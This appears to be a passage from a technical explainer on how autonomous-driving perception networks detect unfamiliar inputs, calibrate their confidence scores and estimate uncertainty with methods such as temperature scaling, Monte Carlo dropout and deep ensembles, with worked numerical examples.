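Suppose five familiar images score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and five unfamiliar images score 0.92, 0.75, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.40. A false alarm is a familiar image that the software flags, and a missed unknown is an unfamiliar image that it accepts.

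| Threshold | False alarms | Missed unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.70 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.85 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.93 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

No threshold avoids both kinds of error. To compare methods without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of familiar images accepted against the share of unfamiliar images accepted at every possible threshold. The usual measure of quality is the area under this curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. In the example, the familiar image scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 80%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

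Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested whether its confidence scores separated CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of other scenes. The AUROC was 95%, although the average confidence in the unfamiliar scenes was 72%. For the digit classifier, the AUROC for separating real digits from random noise was 90%, because most digits scored even higher than the noise. A confidence score can therefore rank images well even if it is misleading as a probability.

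Unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data are harder to detect. The AUROC for telling handwritten digits from printed letters was 85%. For a network trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was 80% for detecting words from tweets but only 61% for words from blogs, which read more like newspapers.

### Better scores and harder tests

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, a method that widens the gap between the confidence scores of familiar and unfamiliar images without retraining the network. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax. It also shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence, the reverse of the fast gradient sign method. This shift tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. In the paper's main example, with a threshold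 that accepted 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues replaced the softmax score with a measure called the Mahalanobis distance. Let h be the list of values that an image produces in one of the network's layers, and μ_c the average of such lists over the training images of class c. The squared distance to the nearest class is

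D²(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how the values vary within classes, so a deviation counts more in directions where training images of the same class differ little. Unlike softmax values, the distances to all the classes can be large at once, so a horse could be far from "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road". This only works if the layer's values for horses differ from those for the training classes, which training on those classes does not guarantee.

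Despite such methods, the 2021 survey still described the plain softmax score as a baseline that was not easy to beat consistently. Later benchmarks are more demanding. OpenOOD, for example, reports separate results for unfamiliar images that are close to the training data and those that are far from it.

Road scenes add another difficulty, because usually only a small part of the image is unfamiliar. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose segmentation network was trained on Cityscapes, which has no dog class. A single score for the whole image could easily miss the dog. Benchmarks such as Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore require a score for every pixel and check whether the high scores fall on the unfamiliar object.

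A method with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. A method that accepts 95% of familiar images flags the other 5%, and at ten frames per second that is one false alarm every two seconds on average. If only one image in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar, there will be about 50 false alarms for every real one. Requiring several flagged frames in a row would remove many of the false alarms, but only if they don't tend to occur in consecutive frames.

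### Unfamiliar does not mean misjudged

Ferreira and colleagues object to trying to detect unfamiliar images. The danger comes from the network's mistakes, and it makes many of them on familiar images while getting many unfamiliar ones right. It is also unclear where "unfamiliar" begins, since every new image differs somehow from the training data.

Suppose a car records 1,000 images, of which 50 are unfamiliar, and its network gets 10 of the unfamiliar images and 30 of the familiar ones wrong. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 100%, would flag all 50 but catch only 10 of the 40 errors. The other 40 alarms would be unnecessary, because the network handled those images correctly. A similar mismatch appears in Yang and Bos's recordings, where a detector that raised more alarms as snowfall increased would have raised them most often where the lidar networks were best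 at finding cars.

The objection is weaker when an object belongs to no known class. A network with no label for dogs cannot label a dog correctly, so detecting that the object is unfamiliar is the same as detecting an error. Software can also estimate unfamiliarity while the car is driving, when no correct label is available.

A runtime monitor checks the network during driving and triggers a safer action when necessary. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch. Some monitors learn from a network's past failures to predict new ones. Others check its output for contradictions or use uncertainty estimates, which can become less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already tested their score on errors as well as on unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%.

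Ferreira and colleagues still want developers to test a monitor against each kind of threat, because a monitor that catches errors in fog may miss those caused by an unfamiliar object. The right response also depends on the cause. If a camera is faulty or the image is noisy, the car may be able to clean up the image or switch to another sensor. Neither would help a pedestrian detector that was trained on images of people in summer clothes and now has to detect people in winter coats. If the object belongs to no known class, the car should not wait for a better label, because the network has no correct label for it.

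Deliberate attacks need their own checks because they are likely to fool a general monitor too. The survey's advice on these attacks is weak because it lists defensive distillation and hiding the gradient among the protections, although researchers had shown by 2018 that neither was reliable.

Engineers prefer monitors that are much simpler than the system they check. A factory robot's monitor can use a laser to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and stop the robot if that distance is too close to its braking distance. A car that followed the same rule would be unusable in traffic because it would stop for everything nearby. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency brake that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser reading does not distinguish between the two, so the monitor may need its own perception network,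 with the same kinds of weakness as the one it checks.

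## Is a network's stated confidence a true probability?

Hendrycks and Gimpel used confidence scores to rank images, which requires only that the scores be in the right order. Software that combines camera and radar data has to weigh one sensor against the other, so it needs the scores to be accurate probabilities. If the camera network reports pedestrians with 80% confidence, about 80 of every 100 such reports should be right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example, in which a car whose network cannot confidently tell whether something is in the way should rely more on its other sensors for braking.

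### Measuring the gap

Let Ŷ be the network's answer, Y the correct label and P̂ the confidence. A network is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Researchers cannot check this condition directly, because confidence can take any value and a finite test set has too few predictions at each one. They therefore group predictions of similar confidence into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that are correct. A reliability diagram plots this accuracy against confidence for each bin. The points lie on the diagonal if the network is calibrated and below it if the network is overconfident. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains, so a large gap may come from only a few images.

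The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the size of its group:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in group m, and n is the total. Suppose a network makes 60 predictions with confidence 0.95, of which 80% are right, and 40 with confidence 0.65, of which 60% are right. Then

ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.65| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11

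This network gets 72 of its 100 answers right, but its average confidence is 83%. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also reported the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of answers. For this network it is 0.15. They warn that this figure depends heavily on how the answers are grouped.

### How networks became overconfident

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues were surprised to find that this no longer held. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100.

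| Network | Share of wrong answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9% | 4.85% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 16.53% |

The newer network made far fewer mistakes, but its confidence was much further from its accuracy.

To find out why, they varied one feature at a time. ECE rose substantially as they made a ResNet deeper or wider. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to make training easier, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but worsened its calibration. Developers had also been using less and less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Calibration kept improving as the researchers strengthened this penalty, well past the point where accuracy was best. They did not claim to have shown that these features cause overconfidence.

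In their explanation, the average loss over unlimited data is lowest when the softmax values equal the true probabilities, so training ought to produce a calibrated network. But training uses a fixed set of images, and a large network eventually labels nearly all of them correctly. Larger logits still reduce the loss after that, so confidence rises to nearly 100%. This matches the accuracy on the training images, but the network is right much less often on new ones.

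"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (Guo et al., 2017) shows overconfidence developing while a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, the loss on test images began to rise while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The network was becoming more accurate but its probabilities were becoming less reliable, so a developer who chose the most accurate version would also have chosen an overconfident one.

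Overfitting may not fully explain overconfidence. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) cites theoretical work in which even simple regression models with few parameters relative to the amount of data are overconfident. In other theoretical results, calibration does not steadily worsen as a model grows.

### Correcting confidence with one number

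Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose an image yields logits of 4, 1 and 0 for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road".

| Temperature | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Empty road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
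| 10 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Dividing the logits by T doesn't change the order of the classes, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same. Defensive distillation and ODIN, both described earlier, also divide the logits by a constant, but for other purposes. The aim here is to find the T that makes confidence match accuracy.

To do this, developers leave the trained network unchanged and run it on labelled images that they kept out of training. They then choose the T that gives the lowest average loss on these images. If β stands for 1/T, the loss for one image with correct class y is

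L(β) = log Σ_k exp(β z_k) − β z_y

Its slope with respect to β is Σ_k q_k z_k − z_y. The average slope is zero at the lowest point, which means that

average of Σ_k q_k z_k = average of z_y

The left side is the average logit the correct class would have if the probabilities q were true. The right side is the average logit it actually had. Suppose 100 held-out images all yield the logits above, and 74 show a pedestrian, 16 a cyclist and 10 an empty road. The right side is then (74 × 4 + 16 × 1) / 100 = 3.12. The left side is 3.79 at temperature 1 and 3.11 at temperature 2. The best temperature is therefore almost exactly 2, where the confidence of 74% matches the share of correct answers.

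The same formula follows from a more general principle. Suppose one wants the least committed probabilities that still satisfy this equation. "Least committed" means having the largest entropy, −Σ q log q, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Adding a multiplier λ for the equation and a multiplier μ for the condition that each image's probabilities add up to 1, and setting the slope with respect to q_k to zero, gives

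−log q_k − 1 + λ z_k + μ = 0, so q_k = exp(λ z_k + μ − 1)

Dividing by the sum over all classes removes μ and leaves the softmax of λz, which is temperature scaling with T = 1/λ.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on many combinations of network and dataset, including these five:

| Test images | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.6% | 0.83% |
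| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| 200 species of bird | ResNet-50 | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| 196 models of car | ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 2.35% |

Finding the best temperature took a fraction of a second. More flexible corrections often did worse. For CIFAR-100, matrix scaling replaces the single temperature with a 100 by 100 grid of numbers. Guo and colleagues fitted these 10,000 numbers on 5,000 images, and the resulting overfitting raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.49%.

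Temperature scaling became very popular, and the software library scikit-learn now includes it. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), the statistician Cox had already used the basic idea in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. The paper also supplies some of the theory that the method had lacked. It shows that raising the temperature always raises the entropy of a classifier's output, and that the rescaled probabilities are the closest to the network's original output of all those with the same entropy. It also shows that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that always leaves the network's answers unchanged.

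Mattei and Loureiro also warn that there is a single best temperature only if the network misclassifies at least one held-out image. If it gets all of them right, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the correction pushes confidence towards 100%. Calibrating on a small set of easy pedestrian images could therefore make an overconfident network even more overconfident. One remedy they mention is to forbid temperatures below 1.

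Temperature scaling has other limits. With two classes, dividing the logits by T makes the stated confidence more accurate but keeps the images in the same order of confidence, so a suitably adjusted threshold catches exactly the same errors as before. Guo and colleagues also assumed that the held-out images and the test images come from the same distribution, so a temperature fitted on summer drives is not guaranteed to work in winter. They opened with the example of a self-driving car, but they tested only image and text classifiers, none of them on driving scenes.

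### Did newer networks break the trend?

The 2017 results suggested that networks would become less calibrated as they grew larger and more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 180 models from 16 families. Several recent families were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. The best included Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with a design first developed for language, and MLP-Mixer, which also differs from the usual image networks. The newest designs remained better calibrated even after temperature scaling.

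Within most families, larger models still had a slightly higher calibration error, but they also made fewer mistakes. The amount of training data did not explain the differences between families. For one ResNet-based model, increasing the number of images used in initial training from 1.3 million to 300 million left the ECE after temperature scaling unchanged at 0.0185. The researchers suspect that a network's design matters most, but they have not shown which part of it is responsible.

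They also asked whether a developer should prefer the more accurate of two models or the better calibrated one. In their test, a system could decline to answer for a fixed penalty instead of risking a larger one for a mistake. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty unless the system declined more than 70% of the time. But in their example, the models differed by 0.08 in error rate and only 0.009 in ECE, so it provides little evidence about models whose calibration differs widely.

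Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, and found all three underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error (0.094 versus 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. Correcting underconfidence takes a temperature below 1, so forbidding such temperatures as a safeguard would have blocked the correction for ConvNeXt.

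Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be useful in medicine, where caution is often preferable. In emergency braking, the effect depends on which output is underconfident. SMIRK brakes only when its combined confidence passes a threshold, so too little confidence in a pedestrian detection could stop it from braking for a real person.

A result on ImageNet also doesn't establish how a network will behave on other data. When Hekler and colleagues retrained some of these designs on four sets of medical images, the relationship between accuracy and calibration changed, and the Vision Transformer lost its advantage to designs closer to the older ones. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), three recent families of models that answer questions about images were all overconfident on medical images, and larger versions were no better. A carmaker therefore can't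 infer from a network's age, size or accuracy whether its confidence will be too high or too low, and has to measure the network's calibration on driving data.

### What a low ECE can hide

ECE compares the average score in each group of predictions with the group's accuracy, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives a simple example. Half of the predictions in a group have a score of 0.35 and the other half 0.65, but the true probability is 0.5 for all of them. The average score is also 0.5, so the group adds nothing to the ECE, although every score is off by 0.15.

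*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that, with unlimited data, the expected calibration error (ECE) computed from grouped predictions never exceeds the true ECE. It also gives an example with two groups in which the true ECE is 0.5 but the grouped ECE is close to zero.

Narrower groups reduce this cancelling, but each contains fewer predictions, so chance pushes the figure up. If a perfectly calibrated network makes ten predictions with a confidence of 0.8, the share of right answers will differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average. With 1,000 predictions, the average difference will be about 0.01.

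Minderer and colleagues found that this effect is smaller for more accurate networks, which can distort comparisons. For one family of models, ECE either rose or fell as the error rate increased, depending on how many groups they used. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) explains that no method, whether or not it uses groups, can guarantee an accurate estimate of a version of ECE that squares the gaps from a finite sample without some assumption about the data.

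The boundaries between groups also affect the result. Guo and colleagues used 15 groups of equal width. Modern networks are often very confident, and *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out that most predictions fall into the few groups with the highest confidence, which determine almost the whole result. Hekler and colleagues used 15 groups with equal numbers of predictions, and Minderer and colleagues used 100, so figures from the three papers are not directly comparable.

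The main result of 2017 holds despite these problems. The ResNet's average loss on CIFAR-100, which is calculated without groups, also fell after temperature scaling, from 1.50 to 1.04. By a rough calculation, even a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of around 1% by chance on 10,000 test images in 15 groups. The corrected figure of 1.26% is therefore close to the lowest likely result on such a test.

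A more basic criticism is that a useless model can have a perfect calibration score, like the network described earlier that reports 70% confidence for every answer. Clarté and colleagues note that a model can achieve this by reporting how common each class is, whatever the input. If 90% of image crops contain no pedestrian, a model that always answers "no pedestrian" with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated but misses every pedestrian.

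The Brier score is a measure that exposes such a model. It is the average squared difference between the probabilities and what was really in the image:

Brier score = average of Σ_k (p_k − y_k)²

Here y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The model that always answers "no pedestrian" scores 0.18. A model that has 99% confidence in every answer and is right 99% of the time scores 0.02. Both models have an ECE of zero. Only the true probabilities give the lowest possible Brier score, so a model cannot reach that score by reporting averages.

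### Boxes and missed objects

For a detector, which outputs boxes, the detection ECE (D-ECE) replaces accuracy with precision, the share of boxes that match a real object. If the detector is calibrated, 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 match one. The result depends on what counts as a match, so the same detector can look calibrated under one rule and overconfident under another. Many researchers require a certain overlap between the detected box and the true one. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) follows the nuScenes driving benchmark and instead requires their centres to be within two metres of each other.

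Even a matching box may be badly placed. A location-aware version of the measure gives each matched box a quality between 0 and 1:

quality = 1 − d / (2 metres)

where d is the distance between the centres. False boxes get a quality of 0. Suppose ten boxes have a score of 0.8, eight match a real object, and each of those eight is half a metre off. Precision is 0.8, so D-ECE finds no error. The average quality is 8 × 0.75 / 10, or 0.6, so the location-aware measure finds a gap of 0.2.

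Neither measure counts pedestrians for whom the detector outputs no box. A detector could miss half of all pedestrians and still appear perfectly calibrated if the confidence scores on the boxes it did output were accurate. Calibration figures for a detector therefore mean little unless we also know what share of objects it finds.

Boxes with very low scores can dominate the location-aware measure, because some detectors output a fixed number of boxes per image, most of them worthless. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to discard boxes that score below a threshold. In its examples, the best threshold ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the detector and dataset, so the developer has one more choice that affects the result.

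A single average can also hide where in the image the errors are. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) measured a detector's calibration on everyday photographs and found that the error grew towards the edges of the image and varied with the width and height of the bounding box. This pattern would matter for a car because a pedestrian stepping off the kerb often enters the picture from the side. The paper proposed a correction that depends on the position and size of the box.

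A detector can also report uncertainty about the position of the box itself. It might place a pedestrian 20 metres away with a standard deviation of half a metre, so the true distance should lie between 19.5 and 20.5 metres about 68% of the time. Beemelmanns and colleagues compare the predicted share with the actual share for every percentage from 0 to 100 and average the gaps. In *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty*, Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2023) found that a detector's predicted uncertainties about box position were miscalibrated on two driving datasets, KITTI and BDD100K. Recalibration reduced the error by a factor of up to 15. The uncertainties were still informative, because they tended to be higher for objects that were more distant or more hidden.

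Recent tests have found some detectors to be well calibrated. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), detectors from the YOLO family had a consistently low ECE in both clear and bad weather. DETR, which uses a transformer, had the largest calibration error of the detectors compared, although transformers had been among the best-calibrated classifiers in 2021. YOLO's detections became visibly worse at night while its calibration error stayed low, which illustrates that this measure does not account for missed objects.

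### Predicting whether the car will stay safe

A planner ultimately needs the probability that the car will become unsafe, which calibrated bounding boxes provide only indirectly. Some researchers now predict this probability directly from camera images. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, did so for two simulated systems and for a Donkey Car, a small robot car that steers by camera. They counted the car as safe while it stayed in the right-hand lane, and trained networks to estimate the probability that it would still be there a given number of frames later.

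They then tried several calibration methods on held-out data and kept the one with the lowest ECE. The table shows the results for their simplest network on the Donkey Car.

| Frames ahead | ECE before calibration | ECE after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.066 | 0.029 |
| 60 | 0.181 | 0.061 |
| 90 | 0.280 | 0.075 |

The raw probabilities were much worse for predictions further ahead, and calibration removed most of the added error. For this car, a flexible correction made of many small steps worked better than temperature scaling.

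The researchers also computed a margin of error for the calibrated probabilities, which averaged 0.063 for the Donkey Car. A forecast of 80% would mean the car stays in its lane in roughly 74% to 86% of such cases. They designed the margins to hold 95% of the time, and in tests the margins held 98.5% of the time. The guarantee applies to the average over a group of similar forecasts, not to a single one, and it holds only if new drives resemble those used for calibration.

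Fitting such a predictor also requires many examples of failure. The team avoided real driving datasets such as Waymo's because they contain few safety violations, and instead spent five to ten hours labelling more than 10,000 Donkey Car images. The method works only for dangers visible in the image.

In a follow-up from the same laboratory, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, let the temperature change while the car is driving. A second network learns to compress and rebuild normal camera images. When it rebuilds the current images poorly, they are probably unusual, and the software raises the temperature:

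T_now = T · exp(w · ρ)

Here ρ runs from 0 for normal images to 1 for very unusual ones, and w is a fitted weight. Raising the temperature to 3 lowers a raw forecast of 95% safe to 73%. The full method adds a similar term for irregular steering and averages the forecast over nine slightly altered copies of the image.

The researchers drove the car around an indoor track about 20 metres long under four conditions absent from the calibration data: darkness, blur, disturbed steering and throttle commands, and delayed processing. The average ECE was 0.274 without correction, 0.218 with ordinary temperature scaling, 0.184 with the best existing method they tried, and 0.116 with their own. The term for irregular steering made no significant difference, because a car with faulty steering soon drifted to places where its camera images looked unusual anyway.

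An error of 0.116 is still as large as the one in the worked example at the start of this section. Calibration also cannot add information that the images lack. In normal conditions, the network's scores separated safe from unsafe moments with an AUROC of 94%, but in darkness this fell to 68%, and to 55% for forecasts 50 frames ahead, which is little better than guessing. Lowering the forecast towards 50% is then the right correction, but the car still gets almost no warning of which moments are dangerous.

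## How can a network express that it does not know?

A trained classifier has one set of weights, but many other sets would fit the same training images about equally well. Networks with those weights would mostly agree on familiar images. On something new, such as a horse in a city street, they might give different answers, and the disagreement would be a sign that the training data was not enough to determine the answer. Temperature scaling cannot detect this disagreement, because it only rescales the scores of a single network.

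### Averaging over many sets of weights

Bayesian statistics offers a way to use all these sets of weights at once. Before looking at any data, the developer chooses a prior p(w), which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights w. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the training data D to give the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

Weights that fit the training labels well gain probability, and the others lose it. The prediction for a new image x is the average of every network's answer, weighted by the posterior:

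p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw

Suppose only three sets of weights were possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the three networks gave "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The Bayesian answer would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.65. The most probable network alone would give 0.9.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network. Even if each weight could take only two values, a tiny network with 82 weights would have about 5 × 10²⁴ possible settings, and both p(D) and the prediction require a sum over all of them. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) approximated the posterior with a bell curve in many dimensions, which gave error bars for the weights and for the network's output. But fully describing such a curve takes a number for every pair of weights, or about 500 billion for a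 network with a million weights. A bell curve also has only one peak, while the true posterior may have many separate ones.

In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, Neal drew samples from the posterior distribution over a network's weights. The method treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape where lower ground means more probable weights. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path for 1,000 small steps, and keeps or rejects the new position by a rule that makes the samples match the posterior. Neal tested the method on predicting the position of a robot arm from two numbers, using 200 training examples and a network with 16 hidden units and 82 weights.

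Each run needed 500,000 gradient calculations over the whole training set and took about four hours on a computer of the time. Neal discarded the first half and averaged the outputs of the remaining 250 networks. The average was slightly more accurate than the best result from ordinary training. The 250 networks also disagreed more about inputs outside the region the training data covered, which is what a safety engineer would want.

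AlexNet, by comparison, has about 60 million weights and learned from more than a million photographs. In the doctoral thesis *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1994), Neal called the averaging "computationally very demanding" and noted that a prior over weights also has no obvious connection to what people know about the task. The thesis developed priors that behave sensibly as a network grows. With some of them, an infinitely wide network becomes a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions rather than to weights.

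### Monte Carlo dropout

Many developers were already training networks in a way that came close to Bayesian averaging, according to Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Dropout sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each training step, which prevents the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on:

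1. Train a network with dropout in the usual way.
2. Run it on the new image with a random selection of units set to zero.
3. Repeat this T times, with a new selection each time.
4. Use the average of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

If the network predicts a number, such as the distance to a pedestrian, and the T outputs are ŷ₁ to ŷ_T, then

mean: ȳ = (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ

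variance: Var(y) ≈ τ⁻¹ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − ȳ²

The first term, τ⁻¹, is a fixed allowance for noise in the data, and the last two measure how much the outputs differ. Suppose five runs give distances of 19, 20, 21, 20 and 25 metres, and τ⁻¹ is 0.25. The mean is 21 metres and the variance is 0.25 + 445.4 − 441 = 4.65, so the standard deviation is about 2.2 metres. If all five runs had given 21 metres, the standard deviation would have been 0.5 metres. For a classifier, the software averages the softmax values instead.

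The theory behind the method concerns what dropout training minimises. Since the true posterior is out of reach, one can choose a simpler family of distributions q(w) and look for the member closest to it. In Gal and Ghahramani's family, a random draw keeps each unit's weights at learned values or sets them all to zero. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Making the divergence between q and the posterior as small as possible amounts to minimising

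−∫ q(w) log p(D | w) dw + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The first term is the average loss on the training data when the weights come from q. Running each training image through the network with one random selection of units estimates this loss. The second term keeps q close to the prior, and under the paper's approximations it becomes ordinary weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Dropout training with weight decay therefore already fits q to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, which stacks several Gaussian processes in layers.

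The result is Bayesian only in a limited sense. Training finds the best distribution in a narrow family, but even that distribution may be far from the true posterior. The developer usually fixes the dropout rate in advance. The noise allowance is also set from outside the network, through the formula τ = p·l² / (2Nλ), where p is the probability of keeping a unit, N is the number of training examples, λ is the weight decay strength, and l is a constant describing how smooth a function the prior favours. In their main experiment, Gal and Ghahramani chose the value of τ that worked best on held-out data.

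That experiment used ten numerical datasets, covering subjects such as house prices and the strength of concrete, and networks with a single hidden layer. Dropout had a better log-likelihood than two specialised Bayesian methods on all ten. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the true answers, so it favours accurate predictions with error bars that match the actual errors. Dropout's typical error was also the lowest, or tied for the lowest, on nine datasets. Many margins were small. On house prices, dropout's log-likelihood was −2.46, compared with −2.57 for the better of the other two methods.

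Gal and Ghahramani showed more directly what the method adds by rotating a handwritten "1" in 12 stages and running each image through a digit classifier 100 times. The classifier labelled the first five images "1", the next two "5" and the last five "7". For the middle images, the softmax value for "5" varied between runs across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A single run could have produced a confident "5", with no indication that the next run might give a different result.

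A network's design affects how its uncertainty grows away from the training data. The researchers trained networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements and had them predict levels far beyond the period the data covered. None of the predictions was sensible. The uncertainty kept growing with distance from the data, as it should, in networks whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It stopped growing in networks that used another common type of unit, whose output levels off.

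### Deep ensembles

A more direct way to get several opinions is to train several networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five, all with the same design:

1. Give each network different random starting weights.
2. Train each one separately on the whole training set, in a different random order, with a proper scoring rule as the loss.
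3. As an option, also train on adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method, with a perturbation budget of 1% of the input range.
4. Average the networks' answers.

A scoring rule S gives a mark to a predicted distribution p when the true distribution is q. The rule is proper if the best possible mark goes only to the truth:

S(p, q) ≤ S(q, q), with equality only when p = q

Suppose that 80% of images of a certain kind contain a pedestrian. Under the usual classifier loss, a network that answers "pedestrian" with probability 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50. The average loss rises to 0.93 if it answers with 0.99 and to 0.59 if it answers with 0.6, so both overconfidence and underconfidence raise the loss. The Brier score, the squared measure used to expose useless but calibrated models, is also proper. Developers of ordinary classifiers therefore already follow this part of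 the recipe.

The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Statisticians often create variety by training each model on a random resample of the data, but each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their results worse. Neural networks can reach many different solutions from the same data, so random starting weights gave enough variety.

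For class probabilities, the M networks get equal weight:

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x)

When the task is to predict a number, each network outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², and the ensemble's values are

μ = (1/M) Σₘ μₘ

σ² = (1/M) Σₘ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ²

If one network estimates that a pedestrian is 18 metres away and another estimates 22, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble's mean is 20 metres and its variance is 1 + 404 − 400 = 5. Of that variance, 1 comes from the networks' own variance estimates and 4 from their disagreement about the distance.

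The largest test used ImageNet photographs and measured only the effect of adding networks, without adversarial training.

| Networks in the ensemble | Wrong answers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Part of the fall in loss came from better accuracy, because the loss measures accuracy as well as the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

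Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters, which were unfamiliar. As they added networks to the ensemble, its confidence on letters fell much faster than that of Monte Carlo dropout with the same number of runs, and dropout remained highly confident about some letters. The ensemble's members agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a "1". Disagreement between networks, like a single network's confidence, therefore may not reveal an unknown object that resembles a known one.

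Ensembles had a better average log-likelihood than dropout on eight of the ten numerical datasets from the dropout paper, but they also had a larger typical error on eight. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe the errors as slightly worse on some datasets, and suggest this is because their loss rewards good uncertainty estimates as well as accuracy. Their comparison also used margins of error for dropout that were 4.5 times too large, a mistake in the dropout paper that Gal and Ghahramani corrected in October 2016. This made dropout's advantage in accuracy look less certain than it was.

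Adversarial training helped with handwritten digits, but on photographs of house numbers its small benefit faded as the ensemble grew, so the paper describes this step as optional. The main drawback of an ensemble is that five networks take five times the memory and computation of one, whereas Monte Carlo dropout stores a single network and runs it many times.

### Noise in the image and gaps in the training

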